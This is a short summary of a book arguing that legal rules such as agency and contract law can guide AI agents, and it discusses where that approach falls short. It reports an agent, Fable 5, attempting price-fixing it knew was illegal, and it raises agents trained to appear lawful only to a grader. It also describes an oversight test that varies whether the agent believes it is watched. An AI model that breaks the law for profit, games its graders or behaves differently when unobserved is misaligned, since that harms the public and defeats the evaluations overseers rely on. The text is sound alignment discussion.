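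Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, thinks the law can also teach agents how to behave in ordinary situations. Other writers, he says, have treated the law as an umpire that penalises bad conduct, and neglected its use as a coach. His example is a user who asks for a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The law of agency and contract already addresses the problems this raises:

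- **Whom to serve.** The agent owes loyalty to the user, so it shouldn't choose a worse hotel because its developer earns a commission there.
- **What it may do.** It needs the user's authority to spend the money.
- **What the user meant.** Rules for interpreting contracts help it weigh the instruction against past bookings and normal commercial practice.
- **What it must not do.** It can't get a cheaper rate by blackmailing the hotelier or hacking the booking system, even if the user wouldn't mind.

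Boeglin argues for governing agents by law rather than by some other code of ethics because law is already binding, written in a form that machines can learn, and more legitimate than rules a company makes up. He expects objections that the law contains bad rules, leaves many questions open, could burden agents with too many requirements, and was written for humans. The gaps in the law are a serious problem, because a capable agent may find profitable but harmful acts that no legislature has thought to ban. In 1984, for example, DuPont faced no legal limit on PFOA.

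In the experiments, Fable 5 tried to fix prices even though it knew without coaching that this was illegal. The hard part is getting an agent to act on the law it knows. Developers would do that with the same kind of training that made o3 attentive to its grader. Such training could teach an agent only to look lawful to a grader, and that agent could pass every test its developer thinks to set.

Law-following agents would therefore still need outside checks. A useful one would vary whether the agent believes it is being watched. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same chance to break a real law, with one convinced that nobody will ever find out. If both refuse, the agent's compliance does not seem to depend on fear of being caught. Nobody has been able to run this test on companies, most of which would fail it.
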